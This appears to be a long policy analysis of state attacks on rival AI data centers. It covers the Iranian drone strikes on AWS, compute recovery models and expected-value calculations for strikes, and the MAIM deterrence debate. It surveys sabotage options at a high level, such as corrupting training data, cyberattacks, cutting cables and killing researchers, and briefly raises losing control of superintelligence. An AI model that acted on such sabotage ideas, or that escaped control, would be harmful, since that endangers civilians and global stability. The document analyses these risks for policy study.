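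Rich Girven of RAND names two more scenarios in the series, Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency. Girven presents the exercises as practice for AI crises in a policy field that is still largely speculative. That is a reasonable aim, and the exercises may reveal options officials overlook or information they would want in a crisis. But the participants play only the American side, so their choices can't show whether China would attack. The designers also decide in advance that a crisis will happen, so the exercises can't show how likely one is.

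CSIS gave the rival a more active part in an exercise on 21 July with members of two House committees. A bipartisan group played the US government, and the Chinese government was played by Red Kraken, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario began in summer 2027, with Chinese forces effectively quarantining Taiwan and American intelligence detecting preparations for a cyberattack.

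This test looked at how American politicians might handle a cyber crisis over Taiwan, not whether either country would attack to stop the other's AI program. An agent trained on past operations may imitate Chinese hacking well, but it has no examples of a Chinese government deciding what to do about a rival's AGI.

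## Could attacking data centers stop a rival's AI program?

Proposals to attack a rival's data centers assume that the damage would hold back its AI long enough to matter. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment calls data centers "soft targets" in EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), and points out that they are on Google Maps. But an AI program also includes things a missile can't destroy, and a country that loses some data centers can build others.

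### What a strike destroys and what it leaves

A strike on a data center can destroy the building, its chips, and its power and cooling equipment. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that a power or cooling failure alone can take a large cluster of computers offline. A strike would also interrupt any model in training, though developers save copies as they go and could resume on other machines.

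Model weights survive an attack on a data center if a copy exists elsewhere. So do the algorithms, the researchers who know how to improve them, and any compute at other sites. The effect of an attack therefore depends heavily on whether the rival has already trained a dangerous model. If it hasn't, losing its largest data centers may delay that model. If it has, it can keep running the model on its remaining machines, and the attack only limits how many copies it can run and how soon it can train a successor.

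The clearest success against a nuclear program, Israel's raid on Syria, destroyed a single reactor that Syria couldn't replace without foreign help. A leading AI program has no comparable site, because one large data center can do much the same work as another. The nearest equivalent is the handful of factories that make the most advanced chips. Many are in Taiwan, so an attacker would have to bomb a third party whose chips both American and Chinese developers use.

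An attacker would probably know more about its targets than the United States knew about China's nuclear plants in 1964, because a data center that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide. But after an attack, nobody could confirm that every copy of the model's weights was gone, just as inspectors now cannot account for all of Iran's uranium.

### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers

Iran's retaliation in the 2026 war reached the Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. AWS said a drone had landed near it, according to Fortune (2026), while *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) attributes the damage to debris from a downed drone. The attacks damaged the buildings and disrupted their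 power supply, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

Around 60 AWS services in the region went down at first, 404 Media reported in *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, and banking apps and companies' internal systems failed with them. AWS divides each region into "availability zones", clusters of one or more data centers, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails, but that design couldn't handle the loss of several. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, taking the whole region offline.

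At the end of April, Amazon expected recovery in the UAE to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). More than six months after the attacks, AWS had still restored only five services at each location, while more than 130 remained disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

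Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere by the time the losses became permanent. An AI developer with copies of its weights outside the region would likewise have kept its models, though it would have been short of machines for a while.

Iran also threatened larger targets. In late March its Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies they might attack, including American technology firms. In April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data center that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle, and released a video that they said showed its location. Iran had not carried out that threat by late October, when G42's data center division still expected to open the first 200 megawatts before the end of the year. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims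 it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Even if the claim is true, the strike would have made little difference to customers, because the Bahrain region had been offline since April.

Iran launched these attacks in retaliation during a war, not to stop anyone's AI progress, and its state media said that the Bahrain site supported American military and intelligence operations. The damaged sites mostly did ordinary cloud computing, and AI data centers tend to be far larger. The attacks are good evidence that drones can disable data centers for more than half a year, but only indirect evidence of how far an attack would set back an AI developer.

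### How concentrated is AI computing?

Clancy, of the University of Maryland, and Naugle, of Sandia National Laboratories, cite the Iranian attacks as an example of what their model describes. They treat a country's AI as a source of national power that depends on how much compute the country has. Compute requires chips, electricity and water, and new frontier models also require data and skilled workers. Growth continues until one of these runs short and the country has to invest in more of it. Some shortages take much longer to fix than others.

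In the model, each of two rivals can add to its own supplies or try to reduce the other's. An attacker would gain most by cutting whatever its rival is already short of. If a country has plenty of chips but too little electricity to run them, destroying some of the chips might barely slow its AI program, while losing a power plant would slow it immediately. But the model is a diagram of causes and effects that Clancy and Naugle haven't yet turned into a simulation, so it can't predict how long any particular loss would delay a program.

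Their supplement also describes eleven large AI data centers, ten American and one Chinese. The figures below come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, and show each site's compute as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Site | H100 equivalents | Direct power (megawatts) | Capital cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Prometheus | 475,704 | 614 | 19.60 |
| Anthropic–Amazon Project Rainier | 471,566 | 751 | 23.97 |
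| Microsoft Fairwater, Georgia | 436,569 | 506 | 13.84 |
| xAI Colossus 2 | 280,838 | 279 | 8.90 |
| xAI Colossus 1 | 275,796 | 498 | 12.88 |
| OpenAI–Oracle Stargate, Texas | 254,674 | 295 | 8.00 |
| Google, Ohio | 235,426 | 543 | 17.34 |
| Amazon, Mississippi | 214,348 | 341 | 10.89 |
| Alibaba, Hebei | 168,128 | 474 | 15.12 |
| Google, Nebraska | 109,880 | 189 | 6.05 |
| Google, Oklahoma | 62,851 | 195 | 6.21 |

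Clancy and Naugle add their own estimates of each site's total compute, water use and floor space. They estimate that Project Rainier has about 585,000 square feet of interior space, roughly ten American football fields, and needs about 458,000 liters of cooling water. (They don't give a period, but their arithmetic implies that this is per hour.)

The three largest sites have 46% of the compute on the list, so losing them would seriously harm their owners. It would harm the United States less, because the list is incomplete. Clancy and Naugle dropped eight of the nineteen projects in Epoch's dataset because some of their figures were missing, and the list also leaves out the many smaller data centers that a government could take over in an emergency. Clancy and Naugle warn that figures like these go out of date quickly. An attacker would therefore have to constantly revise its list of the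 most important sites.

### How quickly compute comes back

The main obstacle to stopping an AI program by attacking data centers is that new chips keep arriving. Suppose a country's compute doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90% of it but doesn't disrupt chip deliveries. The country is back where it started after about 11 months. It reaches twice its old level about six months behind schedule, and four times its old level about three and a half months behind. The delay shrinks because the loss stays the same size while the total keeps growing.

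If the attack also stops all deliveries of new chips for two years, and they then resume where they left off, the rival reaches twice its old level of compute about two and a half years late. Hitting the factories adds far more delay than hitting the data centers, but only if the rival still needs a lot more compute. If it already has enough to build the AI that the attacker fears, cutting off future deliveries comes too late.

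A more detailed simulation of strikes on American and Chinese compute reaches similar conclusions. It also includes improvements in algorithms, which let a developer do more with its remaining chips. Destroying even 90% of a country's compute in a single attack has little effect on its schedule, while destroying chip factories causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long. Repeatedly destroying new data centers as they open causes the longest delays. But none of the simulated attacks launched in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years, and even these attacks would involve several dozen targets.

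As with nuclear programs, an early strike delays the rival the longest but rests on the weakest evidence. By the time the evidence is convincing, the rival may already have installed most of the chips it needs.

The victim can also concentrate its surviving compute. Suppose a country's leading AI company has 20% of the national compute. After an attack, the government seizes 90% of whatever survives and gives it to that company. If the attack destroyed half the country's compute, the company ends up with 45% of the original total, more than twice what it had before. The company would be worse off only if the attack destroyed more than about 78% of the country's compute. A government could do this without being attacked, but an attack would make it much easier to justify.

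Such an attack would be harder for China than for the United States. China would have more targets to hit, and its forces are less able to strike at a distance. It also depends on imported chips, so an attack on the factories that supply American companies would damage its own program too.

The simulation assumes that the victim keeps spending as planned. Private investors might not, since few want to pay for a building that may be bombed. Doug Madory, an internet analyst, compares data centers to ships in the Strait of Hormuz and says that hitting two scares off the others. The evidence from the Gulf since March is mixed. OpenAI had not signed its lease in the UAE by September, according to Hindustan Times, and a consultant told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several developers had become more cautious. But work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the region has generally continued,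 and Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion there by 2030. If private investors in the United States or China did stop funding data centers, the government would probably provide the money, because an attack would show how much the rival feared the country's AI.

### Dispersal, hardening and building abroad

The UAE planned to put five gigawatts of AI computing on a single ten-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi. It is now likely to spread data centers across the country instead, according to Reuters reporting in NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*. Officials are also considering air defenses, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and underground or mountain sites for the most sensitive work. The plan isn't final, and EnterpriseAM reports that it is not expected to affect the first phase, Stargate UAE.

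Dispersing data centers forces an attacker to hit more sites to do the same damage. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together, and distance slows them down, so dispersal used to seem unsuitable for AI. But Epoch estimates cited by Clancy and Naugle suggest that a network of sites could support training runs at least as large as those at a single site of one to five gigawatts. At the upper end of the ranges, the network's run is nearly seven times larger, mainly because it can draw on much more electricity.

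Hardening data centers is a less complete defense. A gigawatt of AI computing costs at least $50 billion, so some protection is worth buying, but Winter-Levy warns that the cost of hardening makes building in the Gulf look much less profitable. Brookings doubts that hardening would reliably stop a long series of attacks by cheap drones. An underground data center would still need electricity from a power plant, which is usually above ground and exposed to attack.

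Building abroad can add to the danger. Foreign governments offer cheap energy, quick permits and capital, but Brookings points out that no agreement with a host country can guarantee a data center's physical safety. Iran could strike American-owned data centers in the Gulf much more easily than any in Ohio. An attacker may also expect a milder response to bombing an American company's property in a third country than to bombing American soil. It could be wrong, especially if Washington had promised to defend the site. Brookings thinks heavy dependence on foreign data centers could encourage such promises.

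A foreign backup is more clearly useful for model weights, because an attacker would have to destroy the copies in every country. But each extra copy also gives thieves another chance to steal the weights.

### Sabotage or bombs

A state that wants to slow a rival without starting a war can try covert sabotage. It might disrupt a data center's computers, corrupt a model's training data or tamper with the chip supply. It could also secretly encourage local opposition to new data centers, which is already strong in parts of the United States. These methods leave less evidence of who was responsible, according to *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, Help Net Security's summary of Clancy and Naugle's model.

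Sabotage is easiest to deny when its effects are small. Training runs fail for many reasons, and a developer may blame its own engineers for a lost week. If several of its data centers failed at once, it would look for a culprit. It would then fix the weakness, as Iran could after Stuxnet. The developer might also cut its systems off from outside networks and screen its staff more strictly. These precautions would help the attacker by slowing the developer's research somewhat, but would also make the next attack harder.

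A kinetic attack can do much more damage in a day, but it is openly an act of war. Syria could ignore the loss of its secret reactor because Israel stayed silent about the strike. An American or Chinese government couldn't deny that its largest data centers had been bombed and would be under heavy pressure to retaliate.

Sabotage is also risky, even when it is deniable. The victim may correctly guess who did it without proof, or blame the wrong country. In a crisis, it may mistake an ordinary fault for an attack.

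### When would a strike pay?

A government deciding whether to strike has to compare the delay it might gain with the danger of escalation, a wider conflict that would cost it far more than the strike itself. In the simplest form, a strike pays when:

chance of success × value of the delay > direct cost + chance of escalation × cost of escalation

Suppose that a strike has a 0.5 chance of causing a delay worth 2 units, where one unit is the value of delaying the rival by a year. The strike causes the attacker a direct loss of 0.1, and a further loss of 8 if it leads to escalation. The expected gain is 0.5 × 2 = 1, or 0.9 after the direct loss, so the strike is worthwhile only if the chance of escalation is below 0.9/8, or about 11%.

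These numbers are invented, but changing them shows which ones matter most.

| | Chance of success | Value of delay | Direct cost | Cost of escalation | Strike pays if escalation is less likely than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 8 | 11% |
| The rival has dispersed its compute | 0.25 | 2 | 0.1 | 8 | 5% |
| The rival recovers in six months | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 8 | 2% |
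| Escalation could mean nuclear war | 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Covert sabotage | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 2 | 11% |

Sabotage would delay the rival only a quarter as long as the original strike, but it has the same threshold because discovery would do less damage. It is also less likely to escalate. If the chance of escalation is 2% for sabotage and 10% for the strike, sabotage is worth 0.18 and the strike 0.1, so a cautious government would choose sabotage despite the shorter delay.

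The threshold in the fourth row is the most relevant one between nuclear powers, but it is too small to be much use in practice, because nobody can tell whether bombing a rival's data centers has a 0.5% or a 5% chance of leading to nuclear war. The formula also treats success and escalation as independent, but a strike that does great damage gives the victim more reason to retaliate than one that fails.

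A government that fears for its survival might value a delay at far more than 2. If the delay were worth more than 16.2 in the original example, the strike would be worthwhile even if escalation were certain. But a delay would be worth that much only if the government could use the time to remove the danger, by catching up, finding a defense or getting an agreement it trusted. If the rival rebuilds, the government will face the same decision again in a year or two, and by then the rival will have dispersed its compute and will have a new reason to want superintelligence first.

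## Can the threat of sabotage deter a bid for AI dominance?

A government that doubts it could destroy a rival's AI program may still hope to deter the rival from a dangerous project by threatening sabotage. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They named it after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

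The idea of threatening data centers predates MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. He wanted its members to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). The threat he proposed would enforce an agreement, whereas MAIM can begin without one because each rival acts to protect itself.

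### From fear to deterrence

The argument for MAIM has five steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could overwhelm its rivals. If it lost control of the AI, they would be in danger anyway.
2. Because of the commitment problem, a promise to use superintelligence peacefully won't reassure the rivals, who will treat the project as a threat to their survival.
3. The likeliest route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next.
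4. Other states can disrupt such a project, because it needs huge data centers and scarce chips, and most AI companies have poor security.
5. They will therefore sabotage it before it succeeds, and a government that expects this has little reason to start.

The threatened responses escalate from espionage and covert sabotage of training runs, to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers, to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest gives the other side a chance to back down. Oscar Delaney's more specific list for IAPS includes hiring criminals to cut fiber-optic cables, assassinating researchers, and exploding a nuclear weapon high above the United States to wreck electronics across the continent. He thinks China would be much less likely to use the harsher methods.

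Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest ways to make the standoff safer. They propose that governments discuss the escalation ladder with each other and say which projects they would not tolerate. They also want governments to build data centers in remote areas, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians, and to learn to tell a dangerous project from a data center that serves ordinary customers.

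### A prediction and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will threaten each other's AI projects and recommends that they make the resulting standoff more stable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the paper blurs the prediction and the recommendation. One defender of MAIM conceded the point in a comment on their article. The commenter explained that the prediction is based on how easy today's projects are to spy on and cripple, while the recommendation is to keep them that way even if technology later makes it possible to hide or protect them.

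In his later paper for IAPS, Delaney estimates how likely the prediction is to come true:

- a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence
- a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attacks
- a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war

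Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. They are one researcher's judgments, and they don't quite measure deterrence, because Delaney's second step requires China to attack, and a threat that worked perfectly would make an attack unnecessary. He does suggest that an American government might not race, or at least not visibly, if it expected to be attacked and to back down.

A reader could accept the prediction without accepting the recommendation. Delaney shows that the two sides would want opposite policies. Supporters of MAIM might want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what they were doing and could hack a data center rather than bomb it. People who would rather the United States race might want it to harden its data centers and threaten severe retaliation.

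Which policy is better depends partly on whether a slowdown would make AI safer. Delaney thinks a slowdown could give researchers time to learn how to control superintelligence. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that years of stable deterrence could make dangerous AI more likely, because each country would want AI that strongly favors its own side and polices its rivals.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

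In MIRI's essay, David Abecassis distinguishes two ways to deter an action. Deterrence by punishment persuades a state that it would end up worse off even if the action succeeded, while deterrence by denial persuades it that the action would fail. MAD threatens punishment after a nuclear attack, whereas MAIM mainly threatens to stop an AI project before it succeeds. The top of the MAIM ladder is closer to punishment, since bombing targets unrelated to AI does nothing to stop the project.

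| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What does the threat deter? | A nuclear attack | A project that could bring AI dominance |
| When would a state carry it out? | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What would the target lose? | Its cities | Its AI project, at least for a time |
| What must each side protect? | Its retaliatory forces | Its means of spying and sabotage |
| What must stay vulnerable? | Both sides' cities | Both sides' AI projects |

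Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, and doubt that MAIM has any of them in the same form. A nuclear attack is unmistakable. The victim can see it coming, know who launched it, and be confident that its own weapons will survive and reach their targets. The weapons also stay under their owners' control, and both sides understand all of this.

Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety answered this and other criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They object that some of these features matter only for retaliation, since a state that sabotages a project before it succeeds doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike. They add that the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody could prove who was responsible. They are right about the weapons, but anonymity is more of a problem than they allow, because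 a state that doesn't know who is sabotaging it, or why, can't tell what it would have to stop doing.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, makes the more fundamental criticism that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, while MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. A government that received an ambiguous warning under MAD could wait, because its submarines would survive a first strike, but a government that waits too long under MAIM may lose its chance to act.

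Hendrycks and Khoja instead compare MAIM to what they call the American "preemption" of Iran's nuclear program, which would be prevention in the terms used here. They wrote this five months before the second and larger war with Iran. The comparison supports their prediction that states will attack dangerous projects, but it is poor evidence for deterrence, because Iran kept enriching uranium despite years under threat of attack. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack, whereas the United States and China do.

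A closer parallel is Debs and Monteiro's model, in which the threat of war deters a visible arms program. MAIM applies the same principle to AI, with sabotage in place of war. As in their model, the threat is a less reliable deterrent if the work might be secret.

*Against racing to AGI* points out that the threat works only if the other side knows about it, and warns that somebody may always have missed the message. Mazarr sees little sign so far that the American or Chinese government thinks in these terms. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and military hackers don't need a new doctrine to start watching a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it, but secret preparations can't deter a government that doesn't know about them.

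### Seeing what the rival is doing

For the threat of sabotage to deter, each side would have to know roughly how close the other was to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons to doubt that they could.

Spies can count chips and data centers, but new algorithms may matter as much and are harder to see. Arnold's example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it needed much less infrastructure than comparable American models. Progress may also come in bursts that end before anyone understands them. Spies would have to watch at least a dozen American companies working at the frontier, many of them at several sites. Spying itself may also cause trouble, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its secrets too.

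Arnold imagines the United States noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that China is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud service. Such mistakes could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that 10 of 200 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that an intelligence agency spots 90% of the real bids but also flags 10% of the harmless projects. It would raise 28 alarms, 9 real and 19 false.

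The opposite mistake is to miss a real bid, and a government that fears this mistake more than a false alarm will want to attack on weak evidence. Its rival knows this, and has a reason to strike first if it thinks it is under suspicion. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND reached a similar conclusion in the commentary that Mazarr quotes, and feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

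Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but say it would be just as dangerous in a race without MAIM. They also think there would be time to notice a recursion, since most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence. Their first point is partly right, because a frightened government might attack whether or not it had a doctrine of deterrence. But that doesn't show that MAIM deters, because a government won't be deterred if it expects to go unnoticed or if it expects its rival to attack harmless projects as well.

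Proponents of this kind of deterrence hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspection. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but can get them only if the threat already works. To get around this, the state might have to threaten other targets, such as harmless AI projects or ones unrelated to AI. Abecassis suspects that governments would resist such blackmail.

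### Where is the line?

Even perfect spies would need to know what to look for. Hendrycks and Khoja's main proposed red line is an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. MIRI objects that this red line comes very late. The step from useful AI programmers to fully automated research could be short, and so could the step from there to a decisive weapon.

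A government could also approach the line gradually, a method that strategists call salami slicing. AI already does a growing share of the laboratories' research, and nobody would go to war because that share had risen from 50% to 55%. An earlier red line, at AI capable of automating research, would forbid a good deal of ordinary progress, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. It would also be hard to tell whether a model would cross that line, since developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do and may find ways to make it more capable after training, and foreign spies would know even less.

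Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and nobody has tested where that threshold lies. Laws often use vague words like "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. If two governments misunderstand each other, early, mild sabotage can show where the line is. They concede that a threat to act when a rival reaches "AGI" would be too vague to be useful.

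Ambiguity can deter, but the examples of power grid attacks and vague laws are easier cases than AI research. Governments don't routinely disable other countries' power grids, so they can stay well away from an unclear line without giving up much. Staying that far away in AI would restrict ordinary work, because companies improve their AI every day and many hope to automate more of that work. A court can also settle what a vague law means, but the United States and China have no such court to settle where the line is.

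A gradual escalation ladder also takes time. Suppose a recursion takes six months to produce superintelligence and the rival notices it after two. The rival then has four months to issue a warning, try a cyberattack, find out whether it worked and decide on something harsher. If the recursion takes six weeks, as some people fear it could, the rival would hardly have time to issue the warning.

### A state may race anyway

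Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out that a government gains little by giving in to a threat of sabotage. If it halts its program, it loses about as much as it would in a successful attack, so it might as well keep going and hope the attack fails. Mazarr adds that if the government reached superintelligence first, it could then prevent the attack.

Abecassis similarly argues that the prospect of a delay probably won't deter a government that believes superintelligence will bring permanent dominance. He has seen this in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both sides kept going more slowly. Abecassis admits that this is a limited sample, and players don't face the consequences that real leaders would.

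Some states also have less to lose from mutual sabotage. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it can't compete in AI. A state with no leading AI project can threaten others' projects without fearing much for its own, so deterrence is mostly one-sided.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. The threat would make the state spend money on protection rather than research. It might also steer the state away from the riskiest methods, and a state that ignored every warning would reveal its intentions. This is reasonable, but it defends MAIM only as a way to slow a race. They also say they don't believe a state would, in practice, race at all costs against such a robust response, but the evidence for this is thin.

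Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a government and that trying costs 10. The rival has an 80% chance of noticing the bid in time and, if it does, an 80% chance of stopping it. The bid therefore succeeds 36% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), and racing is worth 0.36 × 100 − 10 = 26 on average.

If holding back is worth nothing, as the RAND argument roughly assumes, the government races, and the rival would need a better than 90% chance of stopping the bid to deter it. But if holding back is worth 30, because both countries would go on developing useful AI at a safer pace, the same threat would deter the bid, and so would a 61% chance of stopping it. The numbers are invented, but they show that making restraint more attractive can be as effective as making sabotage more reliable. Cautious leaders might also refuse a gamble with a 64% chance of failure, even if its average payoff looks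 good, a possibility that MIRI counts in MAIM's favor.

### Secret and dispersed projects

A government that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its AI projects. Arnold expects extreme secrecy and intensive counterespionage, and thinks a state might also spread false information to make its AI look worse than it is. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy for defying MAIM in which the United States could harden its data centers, make its progress hard to judge, and commit itself to massive retaliation for any attack.

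Hendrycks and Khoja think hiding an AI project would be difficult for now. The largest data centers give off too much heat to be easy to put underground, and protecting every weak point would take so much time and effort that the project might fall behind. They also ask states not to harden their projects so drastically that others would see it as an escalation. If a state did so anyway and refused inspections and talks, they would take this as confirmation of hostile intentions.

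That last step is dangerous, because any government whose data centers are under threat will want to protect them. The UAE began to reconsider its plans for a single giant campus after Iran's drone attacks, and nobody took this as a sign that it sought dominance. Mazarr recommends dispersing and hardening data centers because doing so makes a first strike less tempting. If one government follows his advice and another follows Hendrycks and Khoja's, the second will see preparations for a bid for dominance in what the first meant as a way to make war less likely.

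Security weak enough to expose a company's models to Chinese spies may also expose them to criminals and terrorists. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, asks whether strong security could be bad on balance because it makes AI projects harder for other countries to see. MAIM requires an answer because it needs companies' projects to be open enough for a rival government to watch but secure enough to keep everyone else out.

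### Would sabotage escalate?

The threat of nuclear retaliation might deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might rather risk American dominance than a nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same threat as evidence that ambiguous red lines work. But if that threat has deterred cyberattacks on the power grid, it might also deter cyberattacks on American data centers, which would weaken MAIM.

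Kinetic attacks are a worse option. Delaney notes in a footnote that China's longest-range missiles can carry nuclear warheads, and the United States apparently couldn't tell whether an approaching missile was carrying one. A strike on a data center in Texas could therefore look like the start of a nuclear war. According to Mazarr, the RAND group also doubted that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

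The RAND group also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this mistakes self-defense for aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one disturbing the peace. They think critics who complain about escalation are mostly complaining about the race to superintelligence. They argue that without MAIM, a country like Russia might start a preventive war once it lost hope of catching up with its rivals or disrupting them. A clear ladder of milder responses, they say, makes this less likely.

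*Against racing to AGI* opposes racing but also criticizes MAIM, and finds that both raise the risk of escalation. Nobody has good evidence about which is more dangerous. Threats of milder measures, such as spying and hacking, are believable because states already do these things to each other. More severe measures would do more to stop a project, but threats to use them are hard to believe between nuclear powers. If the milder measures only slow the project, the threatening state has to choose between giving up and doing something that could start a nuclear war.

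### What would make the threat more stable?

Supporters and critics of MAIM agree more about how to improve it than about whether it works now. MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja also say inspections could help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins.

Compute is convenient to limit because, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out, advanced AI needs many chips, large numbers of them are easy to detect and count, and few companies can make them. But setting the limit early means giving up some useful AI along with the dangerous kind, and the limit would have to be lowered as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a dangerous model every year, the limit would have to fall to an eighth of its original level after three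 years. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that such progress would make any deterrence regime temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM would last for some years, until states could replace it with something easier to verify.

Inspectors could check the location of chips, measure how much power a data center uses and visit in person. The research agenda also suggests following up any alarm with more expensive checks, such as sending in inspectors or going through a data center's logs. This could rule out many false alarms. In the earlier example, 19 of 28 alarms were false. A second, independent check with the same accuracy would confirm about 8 of the 9 real bids and only about 2 of the 19 false alarms. The improvement would be smaller if both checks tended to make the same mistakes.

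Inspections also have to catch forbidden work before a state can finish it. The research agenda calls the time this work would take the state's breakout time. If a state could build a secret data center and train a dangerous model in six months, yearly inspections would be little use. Inspections also reveal to a rival where the chips are, which it would need to know to bomb them. Iran's deputy foreign minister voiced a similar suspicion about the IAEA.

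A state that complies therefore needs some assurance that its rival won't attack anyway or use the pause to pull ahead. In the example of the race, holding back was worth 30 and racing 26. If the government sees more than about a 13% chance that it will comply and still end up with nothing, holding back is worth less than 26, so it races. More frightening threats wouldn't help if they also made the government doubt that compliance would keep it safe.

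Delaney thinks the United States would be more willing to slow down if China limited its own projects as well as threatening American ones. Mazarr would go further by having both governments promise not to attack each other's AI programs, which would mean giving up the threat that MAIM depends on. Either promise would face some skepticism, because both campaigns against Iran began during negotiations. Iran had no agreement in place either time, but a government deciding whether talks will protect its data centers would probably remember both campaigns.

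## What could weaken the incentive to attack?

A government attacks if it expects to do better by attacking than by staying at peace. Hardened data centers and threats of retaliation make an attack less attractive. Reassurance makes peace less frightening, and limits on AI could keep the balance of power from shifting. No country has tried most of these measures for AI, so the case for them rests on theory and comparisons with nuclear weapons.

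### Making an attack fail or cost more

In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three strategies for averting an attack on an AGI program:

- **Protect and preempt:** make the attack likely to fail.
- **Threaten and respond:** make the attacker expect painful retaliation.
- **Reassure and reward:** make the status quo better than attacking, for example by being open about the program or sharing technology.

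Protection includes hardening and hiding data centers, and making sure that work can continue if some of them are destroyed. How much protection a country needs depends on how frightened its rival is. In the earlier example, the attacker would gain 2 from a delay, lose 0.1 from the strike itself, and lose 8 if the conflict escalated. If the chance of escalation is 10%, the strike is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 45%. That chance starts at 50%, so modest protection is enough to deter the attacker. But if the attacker fears for its survival and values the delay at 10, the defender has to push the chance of success below 9%.

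That would be very expensive, especially when the attacker may only need cheap drones.

Great powers already have the forces to retaliate, so threatening retaliation requires less preparation. But such threats are hard to make believable when the attack is limited. Few governments would believe that a rival would start a major war over one corrupted training run. It may also be unclear who was responsible for a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination, whereas the source of a missile strike is obvious.

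Suppose retaliation would do 8 units of damage to the attacker, and the victim would carry out its threat half the time if it knew whom to blame. A government that fires missiles is sure to be identified, so it expects 4 units of damage. A saboteur with a 30% chance of being identified expects only 1.2. The threat may therefore lead an attacker to use sabotage instead of missiles rather than call off the attack. This is still an improvement, since sabotage is less likely to start a wider war.

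### Making peace less frightening

Protection and threats do nothing about the fear that leads a government to consider attacking. Patell and Guest propose that the United States address this fear through "restraint", by trying to show that it wouldn't threaten another country's survival even if its AI made this easy.

They reject the objection that this would concede too much. A war with a near-equal would do the United States great harm even if it won, so it has a selfish reason to reassure its rivals. During the Cold War, it sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the standoff stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

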